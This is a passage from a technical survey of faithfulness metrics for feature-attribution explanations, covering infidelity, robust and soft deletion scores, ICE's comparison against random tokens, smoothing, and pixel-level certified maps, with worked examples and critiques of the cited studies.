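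To test the score, Zheng and colleagues took graphs with known explanations, damaged the explanations by varying amounts, and checked whether the score fell as the damage grew. The ideal rank correlation between damage and score is −1. For the score that removes edges, robust fidelity reached −0.99 or better in seven of eight combinations of data set and network, while the usual version ranged from −1.00 to 0.23 in the same seven. In the eighth, both versions had a correlation of exactly +1, so the most damaged explanations scored highest. The suggested cause is that the network may generalize poorly on that task. An explanation that includes the whole graph still gets a trivially perfect score under the robust versions, as it did under the usual ones.

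*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines soft stability for explanations that select a set of features. Soft stability is the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when up to $r$ more features are added to the set. It averages over random additions to the explanation and does not change the feature values.

AGRI-Fidelity comes from work on noisy recordings, but it doesn't average scores over noisy copies either. Madabushi and colleagues wanted to explain classifiers that detect disease from the sounds of chickens. Farm recordings contain a constant hum from fans, and a classifier may learn to rely on it. A faithful map would then highlight the hum and get a high score on an ordinary fidelity measure.

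Their method trains four different networks and marks the most important cells of the spectrogram, a grid of time and frequency, for each. It then counts the cells on which the networks agree. To find out how much agreement would arise by chance, it shifts each network's marks by a random amount of time and counts again:

$$\text{FDR}=\frac{\text{average number of agreeing cells after random shifts}+1}{\text{number of agreeing cells before}+1}$$

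A constant hum looks the same after any shift, so the ratio is 1 and the reliability score (one minus the ratio) is 0. A short cough rarely lines up after random shifts. If it fills 5% of the recording and all four networks mark it, the ratio is about $0.05^3$, or 0.0001, and the reliability is close to 1.

In one test, an artificial high-frequency noise was added to every recording of a sick bird. The ratio stayed near 1 for 81 of these 121 recordings, so the method caught about two thirds of them. The ratio also stayed near 1 for 19 of the 139 recordings of healthy birds. The method would also reject a real symptom that lasted through the whole recording, because the shifts don't distinguish a constant wheeze from the constant noise of a fan.

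Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that reliability in this sense is different from faithfulness. The explanation method AudioLIME scored 0.92 for fidelity and 0.40 for reliability, while CoughLIME scored 0.15 and 0.67. An engineer looking for faults would want a map that highlights the fan, as with the classifier that relies on snow.

| Score | What it averages over |
|---|---|
| Robust insertion, deletion and overall | Copies of the input with noise on every pixel |
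| Robust text scores | Copies of the text with random synonyms |
| Robust fidelity for graphs | Random subsets of the edges removed or kept |
| Soft stability | Random additions to the selected features |
| AGRI-Fidelity | Four networks, and random time shifts of their marked cells |

Only the scores in the first two rows perturb the input while keeping the map fixed, so good results for the other three are not evidence for robust insertion. The case for it still rests mainly on Gan and colleagues' tests of three attribution methods and one network.

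## The view that explanations should be tested against many random perturbations

A photograph with four patches has 16 versions, depending on which patches are missing, and a deletion curve includes five of them. For a 20-word review, it includes 21 of about a million. The map's ranking determines which versions are included, so the curve for the goldfish never shows what happens when the body is missing but the head is still there. Robust insertion and deletion repeat the curve on noisy copies, but they follow the same order each time.

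Researchers can instead choose a distribution of perturbations before looking at any map, draw many perturbations from it, and average how well the map accounts for the changes in the output. They can then compare the result with the scores of random maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes the perturbation distribution among the choices a study should report, because every attribution method makes such assumptions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* applies the same idea to experiments on the internal parts of networks. It defines the score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and adds confidence intervals that stay valid even if researchers check the results as they come in. Stating the distribution tells readers what the average covers, though the distribution may still be a poor choice.

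### Infidelity

The best-known score of this kind is infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Let $I$ be a random vector that the test subtracts from the input $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the attribution map. Then

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The product $I^\top\Phi$ is the drop in output that the map predicts, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared error, so lower is better. Unlike deletion and insertion, it depends on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order.

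In the linear model with weights (4, 1, 2), gradient saliency has zero infidelity under every distribution, because the weights multiplied by the perturbation equal the drop in the model's output. The deletion score ranked different maps first in that model depending on the fill. Infidelity avoids this because the map only has to give the change in output per unit of input, and the test supplies the size of the perturbation. The choice of distribution does matter when the model is curved or its features interact.

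For a given distribution, the best map has a simple formula. Setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

$$\Phi^*=\big(\mathbb{E}[II^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,(f(x)-f(x-I))\big]$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the output drop on the perturbation, with no constant term. Yeh and colleagues write it as a weighted average of Integrated Gradients maps, which comes to the same thing. They also show that several familiar methods are optimal for some choice of $I$:

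| Perturbation | Map with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient saliency |
| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion, once multiplied by the input |
| Random subsets set to zero, with suitable probabilities | Shapley values, once multiplied by the input |
| The whole input replaced with one fixed reference | Any map whose predicted total drop is right |

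A single perturbation, as in the last row, isn't enough because it fixes only the total, so infinitely many maps are perfect. The noisy-baseline variant adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the reference $x_0$ (for example, a black image), so that $I=x-(x_0+\varepsilon)$. The perturbations then vary in every direction, and only one map is optimal.

### Two noise distributions that prefer different maps

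For example, the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ has an output of 2 at the input (2, 1). The noise values are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the test subtracts noise $\delta$ from the input, the output drops by $\delta_1+2\delta_2-\delta_1\delta_2$. The last term is uncorrelated with both noise values, so the best map is the gradient, (1, 2).

If the test instead replaces both features with noise $\varepsilon$, as in the noisy-baseline variant with a reference of zero, then $I=x-\varepsilon$ and the drop is $2-\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. The formula gives

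$$\Phi^*=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}4\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3\\1/3\end{pmatrix}$$

| Map | Infidelity, noise applied to the input | Infidelity, noise as replacement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| (0.67, 0.33) | 3.89 | 1.67 |

Which feature matters more depends on which of the two distributions is used. Near the input, the output changes twice as fast with feature 2 as with feature 1. When noise replaces both features, the output drops by 2 on average, and the regression divides the credit in proportion to the features' values. Yeh and colleagues rescale each map to its best overall size before scoring it. This reduces the losing scores to 2.80 and 1.95 but does not change which maps win.

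Both minimums are above zero because no additive map can reproduce a product. The lowest possible infidelity therefore depends on how far the model is from linear under the chosen noise, so a raw value is hard to interpret without a comparison.

### When smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues also measure max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most $r$. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful, so they ask whether lowering sensitivity increases infidelity.

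They consider smoothed maps, which average the maps of neighbouring inputs as SmoothGrad does. They prove that a smoothed map's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the maps that go into it. For infidelity, the bound is

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{INFD}(\Phi,z)\big]$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the smoothed map and $z$ is a random neighbour of $x$. $C_1$ is small if the model responds to perturbations in much the same way at $x$ and at its neighbours, compared with the errors of the neighbours' maps. $C_2$ is at most 1, and it is small if those errors cancel when averaged.

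The theorem's condition, $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, is too loose, because the proof needs a positive denominator and the denominator is positive only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. Smoothing then cannot raise infidelity above the average for nearby unsmoothed maps if $C_2\le1-2\sqrt{C_1}$. With $C_1=0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be at most 0.6. Yeh and colleagues expect the nearby maps to be, on average, about as good as the one at $x$.

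They give a two-feature function that shows how smoothing can help. Its gradient alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes. At the point (20, 11.9), the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that feature 2 is irrelevant. But raising feature 2 to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this increase.

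On images of handwritten digits, smoothing reduced the infidelity of gradient saliency from 4.12 to 1.84 and that of Integrated Gradients from 2.75 to 1.52. The map optimized for the test scored 0.51. The gains were much smaller on ImageNet, where gradient saliency's infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24. Each figure is an average over only 50 images. The test noise replaced the image, while the smoothing noise only shifted it slightly, so the result is less circular than testing smoothed maps on similar noise would be. As the smoothing radius grew from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

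A study with 16 people suggests that low infidelity can be useful. Participants saw pictures that combined an animal with a caption, and had to use an attribution map to work out which half the classifier relied on. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimized infidelity, 53% with Integrated Gradients and 47% with gradient saliency. However, the perturbations used to produce the first map removed exactly one half or the other, so they matched the two possible answers, which auditors seldom know so precisely.

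### Masking parts of word vectors

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, added randomness to the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests for text. A language model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and their tests set random entries of each vector to zero instead of deleting whole words. If a word has an attribution score of $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the sufficiency test keeps each entry with probability $a_i$, and the comprehensiveness test keeps it with probability $1-a_i$. If "superb" scores 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps about nine tenths of its vector and the comprehensiveness test keeps about one tenth.

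Let $p(X)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full text and $p(0)$ the probability when every vector is zero. As long as $p(X)$ is larger than $p(0)$, the scores are

$$\text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\max(0,\,p(X)-p(X_{\text{removed}}))}{p(X)-p(0)}\qquad \text{Soft-NS}=1-\frac{\max(0,\,p(X)-p(X_{\text{kept}}))}{p(X)-p(0)}$$

Higher scores are better for both soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency. Ordinary comprehensiveness gives the same score to two maps that select the same top words, even if one map ranks them differently or rates them far above the rest. The soft version can distinguish such maps, and it doesn't require choosing how many words count as the explanation. It also avoids feeding the model sentence fragments, although a partly erased word vector may be just as unlike the model's training data.

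Zhao and Aletras checked how often each metric rated a real attribution method above random scores, using five methods on four data sets. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of comparisons, up from 39.4% for the version that deletes whole words. Soft sufficiency did so in 46.2%, up from 34.9%. Both are clear improvements, but choosing at random would give 50%. Ties may have lowered all four figures, because clipping at zero can give the real and random attributions the same score, and a tie doesn't count in the real method's favor. Even so, 52.9% is a poor result for a metric meant to identify faithful attributions.

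#### Maps that keep more words

The soft scores also have a loophole. A map that gives every word a score of 1 gets a perfect 1 on both tests, because the sufficiency test then keeps the whole text and the comprehensiveness test erases all of it. Yet such a map doesn't distinguish the words that matter from the rest. *Noiser* (2025) adds the two scores together to evaluate attributions for large language models, which doesn't close the loophole.

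Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found the problem in practice with decoder-only models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On long film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while the established methods kept between 8 and 21. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while the best established method reached 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

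Their remedy is to make every map keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. They raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$. Suppose one map gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. With $\pi=0.55$, the first map needs $\alpha=0.5$, which turns it into the second. The two maps then get the same result, and any difference between their original soft scores came from the overall level of the scores.

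Raising the scores to the power $\alpha$ keeps their ranking but changes their relative sizes, so the test no longer checks the sizes the method reported. A score of zero also stays zero, so if a map gives zero to 60% of the words, no positive $\alpha$ can make it keep more than 40% of the text.

Huang and Chan repeated the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and took the area under the curve. They measured the change in the model's whole distribution over next words, and averaged 15 random maskings per point. With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. But three of the eight attribution methods had lower average comprehensiveness than random scores on Llama, and two did on Mistral. In the curves they show for short film reviews, most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5.

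They report that Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On Llama, its lead depends on one of the five data sets, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The comprehensiveness score divides by the effect of erasing the whole text, so it can exceed 1. It ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ and was below 1 on the other four data sets.

| Method, Llama | Average comprehensiveness, five data sets | Average without BoolQ |
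|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.550 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.552 |
| Attention | 0.768 | 0.567 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.568 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.502 |

Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops from first to fourth, and Value Zeroing, which measures the effect of zeroing a word's internal representation, rises from near the bottom to first. As with robust insertion, a few cases determine the ranking because the ratio has no upper limit. Controlling how much text each map keeps is still worthwhile, but it doesn't fix this problem.

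### ICE: beating random words of the same number

A simpler way to use chance is to ask how often an explanation beats random words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and remove the rest in two ways. Deletion takes the tokens out. Retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the same data set, leaving out known giveaways such as sentiment words. The share of the original prediction that survives is

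$$\text{NSR}=\frac{s(x_{\text{kept}})-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction and $\emptyset$ is an empty text. The test then runs as follows:

1. Compute NSR for the explanation.
2. Draw 50 random sets with the same number of tokens, and compute NSR for each.
3. Record the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats.
4. Compute a p-value as (1 + the number of random sets that do at least as well) / 51.

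In the paper's example, a model gives the text "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, and the empty text 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the other words gives a score of 0.72, an NSR of 0.79 (0.22/0.28) and a win rate of 92%. Replacing the other words by infill instead gives a score of 0.61, an NSR of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%.

#### How often attributions failed to beat chance

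Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient attributions for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used four English data sets with 500 examples each, which makes 56 combinations of model, data set and attribution method. With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 combinations. Fourteen of these used gradient attributions, which in some examples ranked an opening "a" highest and ignored the adjectives. Another eight combinations had win rates between 50% and 55%, which Basu and Chakraborty call near-random.

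They describe all 18 as worse than random, which is too strong. Nine are within five points of 50%, and the 95% confidence intervals they publish for other combinations extend up to about five points either way. Some results are clearly worse than chance, though, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradient attributions on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

The p-values for single examples are less informative than the win rates. In a separate test on BERT, an older language model, Basu and Chakraborty drew 100 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false positives across many tests, and set the limit at 10%. With 500 examples, no example can count as significant unless at least 50 do. This probably explains why the share of significant examples was either 0% or above 10% in every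 BERT result they list. Detecting a smaller group of good explanations would require many more random sets.

The random sets also match the explanation only in size. If an attribution method selects neighbouring words, deleting them leaves a readable phrase, while deleting random words leaves scattered fragments. A fairer control would match how the selected words are grouped too, as the random rectangles do for images.

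#### How far deletion and infill disagreed

Switching from deletion to infill moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold in 5 of 28 combinations. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, where attention's win rate fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. Gradient attributions stayed at about 83%, so attention did slightly better than they did with deletion but much worse with infill.

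Most gaps were much smaller. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean 4.6, so the paper's argument that faithfulness depends on the intervention relies mostly on a few large disagreements. On long film reviews, infill usually gave higher win rates, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very little that the model can process normally.

Infill also has a weakness, because the replacement words come from the same data set and may still point to a class. A check of 490 examples found such contamination in 3.7%, with a 3-point difference in win rate that was not statistically significant.

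Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting results for both deletion and infill, and treating a gap between them as uncertainty. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the two interventions can share a bias. They support their view with a few cases where they considered the right answer known, including four gradient attributions that picked function words such as "a" and had a win rate of 0% under both interventions.

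The comparison with chance is the more convincing part of ICE. Random controls are not new, but ICE builds one into every win rate. In a related experiment on written reasoning steps, Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw comprehensiveness. In one case, a Llama model's explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 but a win rate of only 19%, because removing almost any steps had a large effect.

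### Objections specific to language models

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call perturbation tests unreliable for large language models. They focus on self-explanations, in which a model describes the reasons for its own answer, but their objections also apply to attribution maps.

The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, but this problem is manageable. Researchers with access to a model's probabilities can use those instead of sampled answers, and others can repeat each run. Scoring random explanations on the same model also shows how much of a result is ordinary variation.

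Their objection about prompts is harder to answer. Language models can react strongly to a missing comma or a change in wording, so a drop after deleting a word may have little to do with what the word means. In ICE's own results, changing the prompt reversed the order of two attribution methods. With one prompt for classifying short film reviews, GPT-2's attention attributions had a win rate of 72.7% and its gradient attributions 62.0%. With a shorter prompt, the rates were 43.4% and 55.2%. GPT-2 was right only 52% and 59% of the time on this two-class task, so results from a better model might vary less. Still, the distribution of perturbations should probably include several prompts as well as several sets of missing words.

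Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model may ignore the text and answer from what it learned in training. Suppose a prompt contains a passage about Marie Curie and asks where she was born. If deleting the passage leaves the answer unchanged, a map that highlights the passage gets a low comprehensiveness score. That score is correct if the model never used the passage, but misleading if the model used it and can fall back on memory without it. The output is the same in both cases, and a random control can't distinguish them because removing random words has no effect either.

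*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tested attribution methods on generated biographies by removing the sentences each method selected and checking whether the new text still implied the original statement. Comprehensiveness stayed limited for every method, which the paper attributes to models producing plausible text from memory. Using invented people or facts could avoid some of this problem, but the test would then reveal less about how the model handles familiar ones.

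Unnatural prompts can also make a model refuse to answer, which a test could wrongly count as the loss of important evidence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses unfamiliar inputs by defining a map as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions. The map's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have included such interventions. Under this definition, a deletion test can't establish faithfulness if the model never saw masked text in training, however many random draws the test averages. Training on masked text could meet the second condition, but it may also make the model better at answering from memory.

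## Whether a faithful explanation describes the model at one input or across its noisy neighbourhood

Supporters of the different remedies disagree partly because some want to know what the model did with one particular input, while others want to know what it does with inputs like that one. The answers can be opposite, even for a model with only two features.

### A model with two correct rankings

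Let the model add 0.4 to its output if feature $a$ is above 0.5, and 0.6 if feature $b$ lies within 0.01 of 0.30:

$$f(a,b)=0.4\cdot\mathbb{1}[a>0.5]+0.6\cdot\mathbb{1}\big[|b-0.30|<0.01\big]$$

At the input $a=1$, $b=0.30$, the output is 1.0. Replacing $b$ with zero lowers the output by 0.6 and replacing $a$ with zero lowers it by 0.4, so the best deletion order starts with $b$.

Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both features before removing either. Feature $a$ would have to fall by five standard deviations to cross its threshold, so it still contributes 0.4. Feature $b$ stays in its narrow window only if the noise is smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which happens in 8.0% of draws, so its expected contribution is 0.6 × 0.080, or about 0.05. The best order therefore starts with $a$.

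| Input | Deletion order | Average output after 0, 1, 2 removals | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | b, a | 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.45 |
| Clean | a, b | 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.55 |
| Noisy | b, a | 0.448, 0.400, 0 | 0.312 |
| Noisy | a, b | 0.448, 0.048, 0 | 0.136 |

The first ranking correctly describes which features this output depended on, and the second correctly describes which features usually support the output when the features are this noisy.

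Very little noise is needed to reverse the ranking. The two expected contributions are equal at a standard deviation of about 0.0103, and $a$ ranks first at anything above that, so the choice of noise level determines which feature ranks first. But if the window for $b$ extended 0.25 to either side of 0.30 instead of 0.01, its expected contribution under the original noise would be 0.59, and $b$ would rank first with or without the noise. The choice between one input and its neighbourhood matters only if the model's response changes a lot within the range of the noise.

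### An averaged score tests an averaged model

The reversal follows from a general identity. For a fixed map, the deletion score is a weighted sum of outputs, with weights $c_k$ that depend only on the number of steps. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\text{Deletion}(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\sum_k c_k\,\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[f\big((x+\varepsilon)_{-k}\big)\big]=\sum_k c_k\,\bar f(x_{-k})$$

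where $\bar f$ is the output averaged over noise on the features that remain. The right-hand side is the ordinary deletion score of $\bar f$. A deletion score averaged over input noise therefore tests the map against an averaged model and not against $f$, and the same holds for insertion.

The averaged model is close to the Gaussian-smoothed model $\tilde f(x)=\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which also adds noise to the removed features. In the example, the two differ by less than 0.001 at every step.

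SmoothGrad changes the target in the same way. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, a paper on making attribution maps harder to manipulate, proves that averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise gives the exact gradient of the smoothed model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\tilde f(x)$$

The proof in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) assumes a model without jumps. This holds for the usual networks but not for the step function above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the identity holds only for the average of the signed gradients. Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values instead, so the result is not the gradient of a smoothed model.

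The identity also fails for the robust scores as Gan and colleagues published them, because they divide the score for each noisy copy by the model's output on that copy before averaging. In the example, this gives 0.726 for the order $b$, $a$ and 0.274 for the order $a$, $b$. Dividing the average score by the average output would give closer values, 0.697 and 0.303.

### The case for the single input

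If a model relies on a fragile feature, an explanation should show this, especially when an engineer is looking for faults. Suppose $b$ is the brightness of a tag that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of its images. The engineer needs to know that the tag supplied 0.6 of the output. An explanation of the averaged model would attribute only about 0.05 to the tag and rank it last.

Such cases may be fairly common. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, note that ReLU networks, the standard type for images, have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that smoothing an explanation replaces the network with a surrogate model, and call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

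Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, put a bound on how far smoothing can move a gradient map from the original. For noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and an input of $m$ values, the expected distance is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. An upper bound can grow without the distance itself growing, but their experiments on standard image sets also found that smoothed maps differed more from the originals as the noise increased.

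Ye and Farnia call this distance the fidelity error, a name that fits only if the original gradient is the right answer. Often it isn't, even for someone who cares about only one input. In the two-feature model, the gradient at the clean input is zero for both features, because a tiny change to either leaves the output at 1.0. A map of zeros would have no fidelity error but would miss everything the prediction depends on. Someone explaining a single input therefore has better reason to use scores that remove features than to measure closeness to the gradient.

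### The case for the neighbourhood

Real inputs are noisy, so an explanation that holds at only one point is of little use for the next input. If $b$ is a sensor reading with a measurement error of 0.1, a second reading of the same object would fall outside the window about 92% of the time. Someone who had learned that $b$ mattered most would then be wrong about which feature supports the output.

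*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) likewise argues that a gradient's value at one point is less meaningful than its average over nearby points. Gan and colleagues use fragile features to explain why smoothing lowered ScoreCAM's ordinary score but raised its robust score.

People who use a network to learn about the world have a further reason to prefer smoothed maps. A doctor may want to know which regions of a retinal image are related to anaemia, and the answer should not depend on which patients were in the training set. Ye and Farnia trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same test image. The networks' smoothed maps were considerably more alike than their plain gradients. Ye and Farnia conclude that explanations need fidelity when used to find the cause of a misclassification and stability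 when used to discover real phenomena. This is sensible, but two networks can also agree because both learned the same misleading shortcut.

Robustness and faithfulness do not always conflict. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model gives robust explanations without losing faithfulness, while for other models, smoothing an explanation can make it more robust but less faithful. Similarly, Yeh and colleagues found that all the explanations they tested on handwritten digits had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. Part of the drop in infidelity may be because the adversarially trained network was closer to linear. An auditor also usually has to explain the model as it is, without retraining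 it to be more robust.

A single map also cannot be accurate everywhere. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem for explanations that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. Even if such an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of that kind can achieve over all inputs. The proof constructs this other neighbourhood along the straight line to the input where the explanation's error is largest. That input may be far away and unlike any real data, so the theorem is a reason to state which neighbourhood an explanation covers, but it doesn't show that ordinary noise will make the explanation inaccurate.

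### Which neighbours count as similar

Researchers usually produce neighbours by adding a little noise to an input, but a model may respond differently to inputs that look alike to a person. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise between −0.05 and 0.05 to copies of an image, and the network misclassified about half of them. With noise up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%. With Gaussian noise of 0.04, it classified about 25 of 1,000 copies correctly.

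Gan and colleagues used uniform noise up to 0.1 and assumed that it would leave most predictions unchanged. Their network and photographs were different, so these failure rates may not apply to their experiments, but the assumption needs checking for each model.

Kiourti and colleagues propose that a neighbour should be close in the model's output as well as in the input. Let $F_y$ be the raw score for the predicted class. An input $\tilde x$ then counts as similar to $x$ if

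$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde x)|\le\delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|\tilde x-x\|_2\le\rho$$

This condition undoes the reversal in the two-feature example. If we keep only the noisy copies whose output stays within 0.1 of the original 1.0, $b$ is inside its window in every remaining copy. The deletion scores return to 0.45 and 0.55, and $b$ ranks first again. But the condition discards 92% of the copies, the ones that someone worried about real measurement noise would want to keep.

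The condition suits Kiourti and colleagues' purpose, which is to measure an attribution method's stability without counting the model's own fragility against it. They compare a method's map of the original input with its maps of similar inputs. They tested this on three image data sets with a well-trained and a badly trained network. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks, while earlier robustness measures ranked them differently.

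Their way of finding similar inputs is less convincing. For each image, they train a separate generative network on about 1,500 copies, which takes 46 seconds for a small photograph and about three minutes for a chest X-ray. One term in the training objective is meant to keep the raw score within $\delta$ of the original. As printed, it reaches zero only when the score has fallen by at least $\delta$, so it pushes the images away from the original output, and other terms have to counteract this.

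The paper's examples use $\delta=5$, which is also a loose limit. If the raw score for the predicted class falls by 5 and the other scores stay the same, a probability of 0.999 drops to 0.87.

Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity, which they define as the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of features and the drop in output when those features are replaced. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had low robustness but higher fidelity. One would expect this pattern if SmoothGrad describes the averaged model, because the fidelity measure uses the original model.

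### What a certified map guarantees

Some researchers go further and prove that a map will not change within a given distance of the input. Earlier certificates mostly bounded a single similarity figure for the whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, and their procedure works with any attribution method:

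1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image many times, and compute a map for each noisy copy.
2. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if it gets the same label with a probability above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain.

If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the certified labels hold for every change to the image smaller than

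$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\tau=0.75$, for example, $R$ is 0.067. This limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares over all colour values. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 of these values, so an evenly spread change can alter each by only about 0.0002, less than a twentieth of one brightness level. The noise used to obtain the certificate is several hundred times larger than $R$ by the same measure. The guarantee is useful against small, deliberate manipulation, but it does not cover ordinary camera noise.

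The certificate also applies to the smoothed and simplified map, not to the map of the original input. In the two-feature example, suppose the method is occlusion and the top half of the features, here just one, counts as important. Occlusion ranks $b$ first on the clean input but $a$ first in 92% of the noisy copies. The procedure therefore certifies $a$ as important and $b$ as unimportant, although the prediction on the clean input depends more on $b$.

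Anani and colleagues measured faithfulness separately rather than treating the certificate as proof of it. They deleted the certified pixels and recorded the drop in the model's confidence. Across 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers, they found that LRP and RISE offered the best balance of certified robustness, localization and faithfulness.

### Three choices behind every score

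Whether to score one input or many is one of several choices that the word "faithful" leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues set these choices out in a general formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's output for the class in question. The three choices are the distribution $\nu$ of altered inputs, the assessment rule $\ell$ for each comparison and the aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$. The paper rewrites eight existing scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The first four rows below are among the eight, and the last row adds the averaged deletion score.

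| Score | Altered inputs | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | The map predicts the change in output | Mean |
| Comprehensiveness | The chosen words removed | The output falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen words kept | The output stays high | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, in stages | The output is high | Mean |
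| Deletion averaged over input noise | Noisy copies with top-ranked features removed, in stages | The output is low | Mean |

Each comparison in the formula uses only two outputs, one on the original input and one on the altered input. Robust deletion, as Gan and colleagues define it, does not fit the formula because it also needs the output on the complete noisy copy.

Two scores are rank-non-equivalent if they rank some pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with one small model. The model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one. The output is 1 when only features 1 and 2 are on, 7 when only features 2 and 3 are on, and 6 when only features 3 and 4 are on.

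| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

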